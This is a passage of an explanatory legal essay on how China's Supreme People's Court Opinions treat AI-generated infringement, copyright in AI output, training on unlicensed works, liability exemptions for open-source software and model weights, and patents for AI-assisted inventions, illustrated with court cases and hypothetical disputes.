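Neither can escape liability just because an AI system generated the fox. According to Liu Yan's report, Li Jian said at the September press conference that each party's liability should match its control over the output and its duty of care. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) lists the factors the judge considers: the type of AI service, the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, what measures it took and how much it profited.

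Most of these factors help to show who could have prevented the copy. A company whose site advertises drawings of famous cartoon heroes has more reason to expect infringement than one that runs a general chatbot. A company that collected the training pictures itself could have checked them. But a user who uploaded twenty film stills to teach a model one character knew best where the stills came from. Profit shows who benefited, not who was in control, though a company that charges for every picture can also afford better checks.

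The notice rule in Article 7 covers only personality rights. But if Ms Qin complains to the app company and it does nothing, the judge can still count that inaction against the company when considering what measures it took.

### The Ultraman cases

The first Chinese ruling on infringing AI output concerned Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television. A website offered AI drawing through another company's model, and users who typed "generate an Ultraman" got pictures very close to the original. The site made money by selling computing credits to its members, according to Shi Lanna (2026) in the Workers' Daily report *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？*.

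On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the site had copied and adapted the character without permission. In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, the lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026) call this the world's first final judgment against a generative AI service for copyright infringement. Using another company's model did not excuse the site, because it still had considerable control over what its users received. The site had no complaint channel, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not label the pictures as AI-generated. The court ordered it to add safeguards such as keyword filters and to pay 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). Wu Nan (2025) defends this approach in the Japanese article *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, arguing that it is reasonable to hold a provider liable if it neglects its duty of care.

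The second case concerned a platform that supplied a large image model and let users upload pictures to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that adapts the large model to draw a particular character or style. Some users made LoRAs from Ultraman pictures and published them, so that anyone on the platform could generate more. On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform itself had not published the infringing material but had contributed to its users' infringement by failing to take reasonable care. The platform had to delete the Ultraman pictures and LoRAs and pay 30,000 yuan (roughly $4,200).

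These sums are low. The Copyright Law lets a judge award between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan when the claimant's loss, the infringer's gain and a suitable licence fee are too hard to calculate. A filter that reliably blocks Ultraman may cost an AI company more than the damages.

### The Medusa case

In Shanghai, a user surnamed Li collected more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens* (斗破苍穹). Li used a platform's tool to train two LoRAs on the pictures, then published and sold the LoRAs. On 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court agreed with the lower court that Li had infringed copyright.

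The platform company was not liable. The judges thought it took considerable skill to decide whether a generated figure was too similar to Medusa, so the infringement was not obvious to someone paying ordinary attention. The company also reviewed models before publication, let users report them and acted promptly after receiving a complaint.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, find that the courts in the three regions agree that a platform does not infringe directly, and need not screen every upload in advance, if users upload the training pictures, write the prompts and publish the results. This matches the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, but in the Guangzhou case users supplied only a prompt, and the court held that the site had infringed directly.

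The results for the platforms in Hangzhou and Shanghai probably differed because of how easy the infringement was to notice and what each company did about it. Most employees of a Chinese image platform would recognise Ultraman but not Ms Qin's fox. An artist who isn't famous may therefore have to find the copies herself and complain before a platform is at fault.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the company behind the image app also built its model. If Ms Qin sues both the company and the shop, Article 12 divides the burden of proof between them.

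| Stage | Who has to produce evidence | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the company | Ms Qin | The company's system generated the picture, and it is substantially similar to her fox |
| The company's defence | The company, as developer | Where the training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with the scientific basis if necessary |
| Claim against the shop | Ms Qin | The shop knew or should have known of her fox and used AI to generate a substantially similar one |
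| The shop's defence | The shop | Fair use or another ground that excuses it |

The printed cards don't show which app generated the fox. The original file would be better evidence for Ms Qin, because China's labelling rules require companies to record the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. She could also type similar requests into the app while a notary records the results.

To prove similarity, she has to compare the details of the drawings. Copyright can protect the combination of bent ear, yellow raincoat and oversized satchel that she gave her fox, but not the idea of a fox who delivers letters.

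She does not have to prove that the company trained its model on her books. In an ordinary copyright case, the claimant also has to show that the defendant saw the work or had a chance to, since two artists can draw similar foxes independently. Only the developer knows what an AI model was trained on, which is the reason Li Jian gave for making developers produce evidence. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this requirement was the most groundbreaking part of the rule because it lets courts look inside AI's "black box".

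The company would have a good defence if it produced complete records showing that it trained the model only on photographs and licensed drawings, none of them Ms Qin's, and an expert explained that such a model often draws animals in raincoats when users mention the post. A company that kept no records could offer little beyond its own assertion.

If the records show that the company used her books, it can no longer argue that the similarity was a coincidence, and she gains evidence for a second claim, over the training itself. The company therefore has to choose between disclosing records that could support the second claim and withholding them at the risk of losing the first. Some companies will probably settle at this point.

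The duty to disclose falls on developers, so it works less well when a provider rents its model, as the Guangzhou site did. That site could not have described the training data. The judge could ask the developer for its records of the data, but a foreign developer may refuse, and accounts of Article 12 do not explain who should bear the consequences. It would probably be fairest for a provider that profits from a rented model to arrange access to these records in its contract.

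The shop's liability depends on what it knew. If an employee typed "the fox postman from Ms Qin's books", the shop has almost no defence. If the employee typed "a cute fox with letters" and had never heard of Ms Qin, she would have to argue that a business printing 2,000 cards should have searched for similar pictures first. A parent who generates the same fox for a child's bedroom wall is in a better position, because the Copyright Law allows people to use works for private study and enjoyment.

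### Whether AI output can have copyright

If a rival copies the shop's cards, the shop can sue for copyright infringement only if the fox picture counts as a work. The Opinions leave this open, even for a picture that infringes nobody's rights. According to Yicai's summary of the drafters' commentary, the answer depends on three requirements in Article 3 of the Copyright Law: a human being created the work, it is original, and it has a certain form of expression. An AI picture clearly has a form, so the dispute is about human creation and originality.

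On 27 November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court became the first Chinese court to recognise copyright in an AI-generated picture, according to Chen Yuwen (2024), *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*. The claimant, Li, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li chose a model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, and set the parameters. The defendant, Liu, cut off Li's watermark and used the picture in an online article.

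According to the court's collection of AI cases, Li won because Li had made an intellectual contribution, from the first idea to the choice of the final picture. Li's selections and corrections also reflected personal taste and judgment, which made the picture original. The AI system could not be the author, because the Copyright Law recognises only people and organisations as authors. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

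The Beijing court later published the judgment as a typical case. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the Beijing court chose the cases in this collection itself, and a selection by the Supreme People's Court would carry more weight. Other judges followed the reasoning anyway. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, mentions a later ruling on a picture called 伴心 that took the same approach, and he thinks supporters of protection have been gaining the upper hand.

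#### Stricter demands for proof

Courts have since become stricter about evidence. In a case that became public in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a claim over pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair that a designer had generated with Midjourney. The designer had no original record of the process and could not generate the same pictures again. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court publicised a similar result in a case over a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had reconstructed the process afterwards, but the court wanted records from the time of creation.

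These rulings don't openly contradict the 2023 judgment, since a user can still win by proving a creative contribution. But the judges treat the technology differently. In Li's case, the court tested the software and found that changing a prompt or parameter changed the picture, which suggested that Li's choices mattered. In the chair case, the designer couldn't reproduce the picture, which suggested that chance had decided much of the result. The same system can both respond to a user's changes and give results the user can't reproduce, so a judge has to decide how much influence from the user is enough.

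The Guangdong High People's Court has told the province's judges to assess the human creative input in AI-generated content and to examine the evidence rigorously, according to Newsgd's *Guangdong court sets standards for AI copyright*. Each judge still decides how much input is enough, but a claim without records of that input will be hard to win in one of China's largest provinces.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the 2023 ruling was right. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, criticises the comparison with photography that Chinese courts have relied on. A camera mechanically records the scene that the photographer has imagined and framed, but an AI model turns a description into a picture partly by itself. Zhang would protect AI output only if the user could picture the result beforehand, had reasonable control over how the system produced it and kept a record of the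 process. Li's portrait might still qualify under this test, but a shop that accepted the first fox image it saw would have no claim.

Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, add that a long, elaborate prompt does not necessarily make the output original. They also reject the argument that AI needs extra encouragement from copyright. They say the industry can work without it and that more protection could discourage traditional artists. Cao goes further, opposing copyright in individual AI outputs, though he would protect collections that someone has selected and arranged.

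The stricter approach seems better. An AI system can generate thousands of fox images in an afternoon, and if copyright protected each one, artists like Ms Qin could face claims from people who had done little more than press a button. But a test based on records favours companies that save everything over amateurs who don't know they need to.

In their commentary, the drafters also justify the gap by saying that no country has yet laid down a rule on copyright in AI output. That is overstated. As Zhang notes, Britain created a category for computer-generated works in 1988. It is doubtful whether that rule suits today's systems, but it shows that a legislature can settle the question. The Supreme People's Court's press release cites a recent State Council plan that calls for better rules on AI output, and the court's own plan for 2026 to 2030 also covers the subject.

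### Competition law as a substitute

A shop without copyright in its AI-generated fox may still have a claim under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law if a rival uses the fox to make customers think the rival's cards come from the shop. The shop would need to show that customers already associated the fox with its products, which is difficult for a new design.

Article 12 also covers businesses that use AI output to compete unfairly. Li Jian's examples in Meng Yaxu's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) include invented traffic figures and reviews, and face-swapped science videos that advertise a product. MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has also published nine typical cases on unfair competition, some of them involving AI-generated content. Lower courts can therefore deal with some disputes over AI output without deciding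 whether copyright protects it.

### The arguments over training

The drafters' commentary sets out two views on training with unlicensed works. Some of those consulted wanted to treat it as fair use, or as no infringement at all. They argued that training, like human learning, does not stop people from buying or reading the original work and usually does not reproduce it. They also thought that developers could not realistically negotiate with very many scattered rights holders.

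Others objected that a model can sometimes reproduce works from its training data or generate content that competes with them. They also thought commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that existing law had no exception for either.

One weakness in the comparison with learning is that a developer has to copy pictures onto its own computers before training can start, whereas a student can learn to draw from library books without copying the books. The Copyright Law expressly mentions digitisation as a form of copying. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, thought in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that courts might well treat loading and storing works for training as infringement.

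The argument about cost is stronger, though it holds less well for books than for pictures scattered across the internet. Zhang Hongbo, who runs the China Written Works Copyright Society, told Workers' Daily that organisations like his could offer blanket licences and that developers should pay before they train. A blanket licence would spare a developer thousands of separate contracts, but it would not cover authors the society doesn't represent or most amateur posts.

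Publishers are also developing their own market. In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations called for works to be used only with authorisation and for shared collections of licensed texts. Some publishers are also training models on their own books. If a developer can buy such a collection, taking the same books without paying hurts the publisher's business even if the model never repeats a sentence from them.

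Some Chinese books now carry a notice forbidding AI training, though one editor admitted to Workers' Daily that a notice could hardly prevent it. In the European Union, commercial developers may generally mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a suitable form. Chinese law has no such permission, so a notice in a Chinese book does not function as an opt-out.

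### The missing exception

Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the situations in which people may use a work without permission or payment, such as private study, quotation and news reporting. Even then, the use must not interfere with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The research exception allows researchers to copy a small amount of published material, so it would be hard to apply to a company that copies millions of books.

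The list also includes other situations "provided by laws and administrative regulations", but no such law or regulation allows AI training. Cai and Qiu therefore conclude that training fails at the first step, before a judge can consider whether it harms anyone. US fair use gives judges more freedom because it is an open test in which they weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the work.

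Chinese judges have borrowed from that test before. In a 2011 policy document, the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider very similar factors where innovation or business development really requires it. Some scholars think this opened the list in Article 24 to other situations. Others say it only helps judges interpret the situations already listed. The second view fits the wording of the statute better, and a policy document cannot override a statute. Developers also get little help from an earlier lawsuit by a Chinese author against Google, in which the Beijing courts accepted the display of short extracts but found that scanning her whole book infringed her copyright.

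The Supreme People's Court's amended interpretation on copyright disputes, in force since 1 September 2026, does not fill the gap. Only a statute or an administrative regulation, not a judicial interpretation, can add an exception to Article 24. Six days after the amendment took effect, the court announced that it was not yet ready to rule on training.

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to use lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights during training, but they also do not settle the dispute over whether unlicensed training infringes those rights. Liu Xiaochun, who directs a centre for internet law at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes amending the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations to exempt works that companies use only for training. Under this proposal, courts would deal with infringing output first.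 Amending the regulations looks quicker, since the State Council can do so without waiting for the legislature.

### How lower courts can decide in the meantime

Suppose the app company's records show that it copied 14 of Ms Qin's books from a bookseller's website to train its model, and she sues over the training as well as the cards. The result could depend on which earlier reasoning the judge follows.

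In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the court said that a model generally uses works in training to learn their ideas, style and patterns, keeps them only temporarily and doesn't show them to the public. The court said this could be fair use unless there was proof that the developer wanted to use the original expression, that the training affected the work's normal use or that it unreasonably harmed the owner. Under this approach, the company would probably win on the training claim unless Ms Qin could prove one of those three things. Losing commissions to the app might be enough, but she would need evidence from her customers.

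The Hangzhou reasoning has limited authority. It appears in the part of the judgment on remedies, where the court explained why the platform did not have to delete all its Ultraman data. The rights holder appealed on other points, so the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court expressly declined to review the question when it upheld the decision on 30 December 2024. The lower court's test also would not protect the users' Ultraman LoRAs, because their whole purpose was to reproduce the character.

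The judges in the Medusa case reached a similar result without relying on fair use. They described the reproduction right as a right to control whether people encounter the work again. They said a LoRA stores a statistical compression of the pictures and may never reproduce any of them. Li infringed this right only when the LoRA generated a figure substantially similar to Medusa. Ms Qin could therefore recover for the fox on the cards, but not for training that never produced a similar picture.

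This reasoning helps developers, but the court applied it to a small add-on that a user had trained. It does not fully answer the objection that a company makes ordinary digital copies of whole books before training. Cai and Qiu doubt whether the existing cases can guide a court when a developer has collected the data itself and its output resembles no particular work.

A third judge could read Article 24 strictly and find that copying the books was an infringement. As with personal data, deleting the whole model would usually go too far as a remedy, but the judge could award her a reasonable licence fee. Cao proposes compensation for people whose work trains language models, but through a general system rather than separate lawsuits.

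If the company had taken the books from a pirate website, the judge might not need to settle any of this. Cai and Qiu regard training on unlawfully obtained works as infringement. Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Shanghai Securities News in *训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺* (2026) that the source of the data is important in judging infringement. In May 2026, four government departments, including the National Copyright Administration, began a campaign against online piracy that prioritizes AI and covers training data.

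Judges can also treat platforms differently according to what they do with users' uploads. Wang Hua, a Beijing lawyer quoted in Workers' Daily, suggests that a platform which uses a file only to answer one request should get some of the protection the law gives neutral online services. If the platform keeps the file to improve its model, it is using the work for its own benefit and should check the source more carefully. This distinction is practical because the platform's records and user agreement will usually show what happened to the file.

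### Which courts hear these cases

The internet courts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou decided many of the early cases, but they no longer hear ordinary lawsuits over online copyright. Under rules that took effect on 1 November 2025, these go to other local courts, according to the law firm SLW. The Supreme People's Court said it wanted the internet courts to concentrate on new and complex online disputes. A lawsuit over AI training is new and complex, but the rules removed the whole category of copyright disputes over online works from the internet courts, so a claim like Ms Qin's would normally start in a local court with authority over intellectual property.

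If the app company is in Hangzhou and the shop is in Shanghai, Ms Qin may be able to sue them both in either city. An appeal in Shanghai would normally go to the Intellectual Property Court, so a trial judge there has good reason to follow that court's reasoning in the Medusa case. An appeal in Hangzhou would normally go to the Intermediate People's Court, which left the training question open. Ms Qin's lawyer might therefore prefer Hangzhou for the claim over the 14 books, even though the only ruling there on training favoured the developer's side.

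## Open-source AI software and exemption from liability

Companies that build AI products usually include some software that others have published free of charge, and a mistake in that software can injure a customer. One provision of the Opinions covers when judges should exempt its publishers from liability.

Mr Wen, a volunteer, writes a module that turns photographs of medicine labels into text, and he posts it online for anyone to use. He explains on his page that the module sometimes misses a decimal point in poor light and that a person should check every result. A company builds the module into a talking label reader for people with poor eyesight but leaves out the check. The device tells Mrs Luo to take 5 mg of a drug instead of 0.5 mg, and her hospital treatment costs 60,000 yuan (roughly $8,400).

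### What the author gives away

An open-source licence is the copyright holder's written permission, given to everyone in advance, to run, read, change and share the code, as Robertson (2026) explains in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than credit. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who passes the software on to give recipients the same freedoms. Under either kind, the company did not have to ask Mr Wen or even tell him about the device. If he corrects the module later, only the people who choose to download the correction will get it.

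Many AI companies also publish model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and train it further, for example to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. However, a security blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome points out that people who can download the weights may still know nothing about the training data or the training code. Developers therefore disagree about what "open-source AI" means. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on China's open-source community, also mentions this dispute.

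### The two parts of the rule

The provision is among the articles on intellectual property, and You Yunting quotes it in full. The first part covers everyone who develops or provides open-source software, including people who modify it and publish their own version. In deciding their liability, the judge should consider the following factors, among others, and grant an "appropriate" exemption:

- the type of open-source licence
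- the specific restrictions on rights
- the safety and compliance measures
- how much information they disclosed

The second part covers people who provide some of the code modules needed to develop AI software as open source and free of charge. If someone else's use of a module causes an infringement, the court may find the provider not liable, provided they have publicly explained the module's functions and safety risks.

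Mr Wen meets this condition, but the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. An author who does not meet the condition is not automatically liable. If Mr Wen had not mentioned decimal points, Mrs Luo would normally still have to prove that he was at fault, and she might fail if he could not have known about the problem.

Similarly, under Article 662 of the Civil Code, a donor is generally not liable for defects in a gift unless the donor deliberately hid them or guaranteed there were none. Mrs Luo received nothing from Mr Wen, so the article does not govern her case, but it shows that Chinese law already holds people who give things away to a lower standard.

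The provision is better read as covering injury cases such as Mrs Luo's as well as copyright and patent disputes. The Chinese word for infringement (侵权) also covers injuries, and a duty to explain "safety risks" would make little sense in a rule that was only about copying. A judge could still limit the provision to copyright and patent disputes because of where it appears.

### Who pays the injured customer

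The exemption protects Mr Wen, but the company remains liable. The label reader is a physical device, so Sun Haoliang's classification places it under product liability, and Mrs Luo does not have to show that the company was careless. The company chose the module and sold the device, so it cannot avoid liability by showing that a volunteer wrote the faulty code.

If the company had sold only a phone app, a court might treat the app as a service, as the Hangzhou court did with the chatbot. Mrs Luo would then have to prove fault. She could point to Mr Wen's page, where he had told the company what might go wrong and how to prevent it. His disclosure therefore protects him and also helps her case against the company.

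An exemption could still reduce what a victim receives. Suppose the judge in the app case thinks Mr Wen contributed 20% of the harm but excuses him. If the company pays only its 80% share, Mrs Luo loses 12,000 yuan. The Opinions do not specify who bears an excused share. The company should bear it, since it made money from the app and could have tested it.

The company might then try to recover some of the money from Mr Wen. The disclaimer in his licence helps him against the company, which accepted it when it used the module. However, the Civil Code does not let a disclaimer cover property losses caused deliberately or by gross negligence. The disclaimer does not protect him against Mrs Luo, who never agreed to it.

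### Disclaimers and disclosures

The day after the court issued the Opinions, You Yunting published a review of the licences of four leading Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 used the standard MIT licence, which he described as two paragraphs long. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had similarly short licences, and Qwen3.8-27B used the longer Apache 2.0 licence. All four licences disclaimed liability, but none described the model's purpose or risks.

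You doubts that judges will accept a standard disclaimer as an explanation of risks. He thinks developers should state, for example, that a model invents facts and that people could misuse it for deepfakes. He thinks they should also describe the intended uses and known limits, list prohibited uses, and provide a way to report problems. He believes the licences are so short partly because a customer's legal department approves a simple text faster, which helps a model to spread.

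His warning is useful, but the companies may be better prepared than their licences suggest. The provision requires a public explanation but doesn't specify where it must appear, and developers often describe a model in a separate document called a model card. DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, as Cheng Qian (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In it, DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model, covering intended uses, known limitations, test results and the reasons for releasing the model. A judge should accept such a card if people downloading the model can easily find it.

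Prohibited uses are more difficult because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. A ban on medical use might persuade a judge that the developer was careful, but the software would no longer be open source under that definition. Mr Wen avoided this problem by warning people without forbidding anything.

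No developer can list every way a general-purpose model might fail, but it would be reasonable to require developers to disclose the risks they knew about or could have found with tests suited to their resources. Under this standard, DeepSeek would have to do much more than Mr Wen.

### Whether weights are "code modules"

Weights are numbers, which programmers do not usually call code. The wording also refers to "some" of the modules needed to develop AI software, which describes a component like Mr Wen's label reader better than a complete model that people can use straight away. A judge who read the second part literally could refuse to apply it to DeepSeek's models.

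A developer would reply that its model is a component too, because other companies build products on it. Yicai counts foundation models, along with training tools and other software, as part of the open-source ecosystem on which AI development depends. The court's main reason for the exemption, that developers can't control later use, also applies to published weights. Article 2 of the Opinions directs judges to distinguish open from closed models, so the drafters clearly had models in mind.

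Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them matters less than it first appears, because even if weights are not code modules, their developer can ask for an "appropriate" exemption under the first part. The judge would examine safety measures and disclosure in more detail and could reduce the developer's liability without removing it. That closer examination seems right for a model that millions of people use.

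### Free models from companies that sell services

Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and sells computing services that customers can use to run them. Wider use of the free models may bring it more customers.

The drafters' commentary, as Yicai summarises it, distinguishes developers who offer open-source software for free from those who supply it commercially. Free developers owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from licensing and generally have little control over how others use their modules. Alibaba's models would count as free if the test is income from licensing, but probably not if the test is whether the company acts commercially.

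The European Union's new Product Liability Directive uses the second test and excludes free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. Chinese judges could adopt a similar test, but it would deny the full exemption to most companies that release China's leading models. They could instead weigh the commercial benefit alongside the other factors. A company that earns money indirectly from a free model can afford to test the model, and a judge can expect it to.

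A company can be both an open-source developer and a service provider. When DeepSeek runs a model on its website, it is a service provider and has to respond to notices under Article 7, even if it also offers the weights for download. If another business downloads the weights and runs its own chatbot, that business is the provider and has to respond instead.

### When someone breaks the licence

The company that made the label reader might have broken Mr Wen's licence, for instance by removing his name or, if the licence is copyleft, by keeping its modified code secret. The provision makes the licence relevant to liability but does not specify the consequences of a breach.

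Existing law gives Mr Wen a claim of his own. In 2021 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court treated the GPL as a contract. A company had used GPL software in its app without publishing the source code, and the court held that it had therefore lost its permission to use the software and infringed copyright. Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, thinks the Opinions now in substance recognise the legal effect of open-source licences.

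The breach does not by itself give Mrs Luo a claim, because removing a name injures nobody. If the company had instead ignored a safety condition, such as a requirement to keep the warning about decimal points with every copy, the breach would help her case as evidence of carelessness.

A breach might also affect whether later distributors are exempt. Suppose another volunteer adapts Mr Wen's module to read handwriting, deletes the warning and publishes the new version free of charge. Mr Wen should keep his exemption, since he warned everyone who obtained the module from him. The second volunteer does not meet the condition, having published the new version without explaining its risks.

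### "Open source is exempt"

Shen Weixing summarised the rule for the state broadcaster as "open source is exempt" (开源免责), because the software is free and its developers cannot control what happens later. His reasons match the drafters', but his summary leaves out the judge's discretion and the duty to explain the software's functions and risks.

People's Court Daily stays closer to the text, describing the approach as weighing all the circumstances and granting an appropriate exemption. Fang Jianzhong writes that open-source developers who meet certain conditions can have their liability reduced or reasonably divided. According to Zhao Jingwu, the factors help a judge decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and the rule does not give developers complete immunity.

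The difference between Shen's summary and the actual text could decide a case. In the Hangzhou Ultraman dispute, users published add-ons that made an image model draw the character. If one of them had given an add-on away and accurately described its function and copyright risk, that user could argue that the second part of the rule applied. The argument would succeed under Shen's summary, but under the actual text a judge could reject it because the add-on's whole purpose was to copy a protected character. The same discretion would apply to a free tool that removes the clothes from photographs of real people, even if its author described it honestly.

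### The arguments for exemption and for limits

China could lose a lot if developers stop publishing open models. Xinhua reported from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that the country still led on measures such as downloads of open models and the number of models derived from them. Tencent made its latest model, Hy4 preview, open from the day of its release. Many Chinese businesses build on such models, so heavy liability for developers would also affect companies that don't train their own.

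Cheng Zijiao argues that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. That is probably true, but fault is already the usual basis of liability in China, so a volunteer who took reasonable care should win even without the exemption. The exemption mainly makes contributors more confident of winning, perhaps at an earlier stage. That confidence still matters for someone like Mr Wen, who earns nothing from his module and might take it down after one lawyer's letter.

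Open models can also improve security. According to the iThome post, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportedly used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate an attack, because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its defensive work from hacking.

The argument for limits is that a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, does not object to publishing weaker models but worries about models that could help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to closed models, but that does not reduce the risk.

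DeepSeek accepts part of the argument in its policy. It compares each new model with others on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

| Level of risk in an area | Whether DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes |
| At or above that model, but below the world's leading models | Only with extra safety measures and the approval of its ethics committee |
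| Level with or above the world's leading models | No, unless its analysis shows a documented safety margin |

Zhao Pengchao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that, before publishing weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download it will not have those safeguards. A court could count these tests in DeepSeek's favour as safety measures. If DeepSeek skipped them, a claimant could cite the company's own policy against it.

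One weakness is that the first threshold rises whenever any company publishes a more capable open model. Each release may then add little risk beyond what is already available, even as the total risk keeps growing.

Even without an exemption, a court would struggle to deal with the worst outcomes. A hospital shut down by a cyberattack would have to identify the model the attacker used and prove that the developer was careless to publish it. The losses could also exceed everything the developer owned.

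## Inventions made with AI, technology contracts and rights in data

Most companies that spend money on AI want something of their own in return, such as a patent, a system that works as the supplier promised, or data that rivals don't have. Three of the five intellectual property articles in the Opinions cover these interests.

### Which algorithms can get a patent

A Chinese invention patent gives its owner exclusive rights for 20 years. The Patent Law protects technical solutions, but not mathematics or business ideas as such. Yicai reports that, under the Opinions, an AI-related invention is patentable subject matter if it uses technical means that follow natural laws, solves a technical problem, and produces a technical effect that accords with natural laws.

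Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to detect from vibration that a train's wheel bearing is about to fail. This passes, because wear physically changes the vibration, and finding a worn bearing before it breaks is a technical problem with a technical result. The same kind of network would not pass if a bank trained it to predict share prices from past prices. The patent office rejects a similar example in its Examination Guidelines, on the prices of financial products, because prices follow economic laws rather than natural ones. The mathematics could be identical in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the data measure and what the result is used for.

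An algorithm can also be eligible for a patent if it makes the computer itself work better. The Guidelines accept a training method that runs faster because it adapts the work to the available processors. The bank could therefore patent such a method, even though it can't patent the price forecast.

The test was already in the Guidelines, so the court has mainly confirmed the office's approach. This matters because disputes over whether an invention is patentable can end up before the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court. The Intellectual Property Court concluded 3,146 cases of all kinds in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *Supreme People's Court Releases the Summary of Judgments by the Intellectual Property* (2026).

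An invention that passes the test must also be new and inventive to be patented. The application must explain it well enough for an ordinary specialist to carry it out, which is hard when the inventor doesn't fully know why a network works. The patent office amended the Guidelines in November 2025 (decision reprinted in Nanhu Intellectual Property News, 2025). One new example is an application for a model that predicts cancer from blood tests and facial images. The application fails because it doesn't show which measurements are related to the disease.

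The Opinions also exclude inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. The amended Guidelines give the example of a driverless car that uses pedestrians' sex and age to decide whom to hit. The last exclusion covers inventions to which no natural person made a substantive contribution.

### The chemist and the list of molecules

A person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor if they made a creative contribution to its substantive features, roughly those that set it apart from what was already known. The wording comes from the Patent Law's implementing regulations, under which people who only organise the work, provide equipment or help with routine tasks are not inventors.

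Suppose Ms Shao, a chemist, wants a molecule that blocks an enzyme bacteria need to survive, and an AI system gives her a ranked list of 200 candidates. If she orders the first one and a laboratory's standard test shows that it works, she has contributed very little to its structure. But if she skips to number 37 because she can see that the first 36 would break down in the liver, and then changes part of the molecule so that it dissolves, she is almost certainly the inventor.

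The case in between, where she picks number 37 and changes nothing, is difficult. The inventor rule doesn't specify whether choosing is enough. Choosing should be enough if it took knowledge that the ranking didn't reflect. Chemists have long found drugs by screening compounds they didn't design, and people still regard those drugs as having inventors.

Whether the researcher is an inventor also depends on what the patent claims. If she discovers that the top-ranked molecule kills a parasite nobody had asked the system about, she contributed that use, even if the system generated the structure. The people who built the system could also be inventors if they shaped it for this problem, for instance by designing its scoring method around the enzyme, but not if they only supplied a general model.

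Ms Shao's employer would normally own the patent, but the law entitles the inventor to be named and rewarded, so she has a financial interest in the answer.

### Whether an AI can be the inventor

The patent office had settled its position before the court acted. Its trial guidance of December 2024, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）*, separates AI-assisted inventions from AI-generated ones. According to the office's accompanying answers to common questions, a natural person makes a substantive contribution to the first but not the second. An AI can't be the inventor of either, because the Civil Code doesn't recognise it as a person who can hold rights. The Guidelines in force since 1 January 2026 expressly forbid applicants from listing an AI system as an inventor, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026).

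The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested this rule by filing patent applications in many countries that name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. China's patent office rejected his application and upheld the rejection on re-examination. His challenge was still pending before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court when ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule* covered the Opinions. Thaler will probably lose, since the Opinions require a human contribution. His case doesn't raise the harder question of how much a human has to contribute, because he says that no human made the invention. ip fray expects later litigation to test that question.

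Rivals have a reason to bring such cases, because a Chinese patent can be invalidated for covering unpatentable subject matter, although naming the wrong inventor is not a separate ground. The Opinions treat the lack of a human contribution as an exception to patentable subject matter, so a generic drug maker could argue that Ms Shao's patent is invalid because the AI did all the work. Her best evidence against this would be her notes on why she rejected the first 36 molecules. An applicant whose AI did do all the work has an incentive to name an employee as the inventor and not disclose the AI's role, and an examiner who sees only the application will rarely be able to tell.

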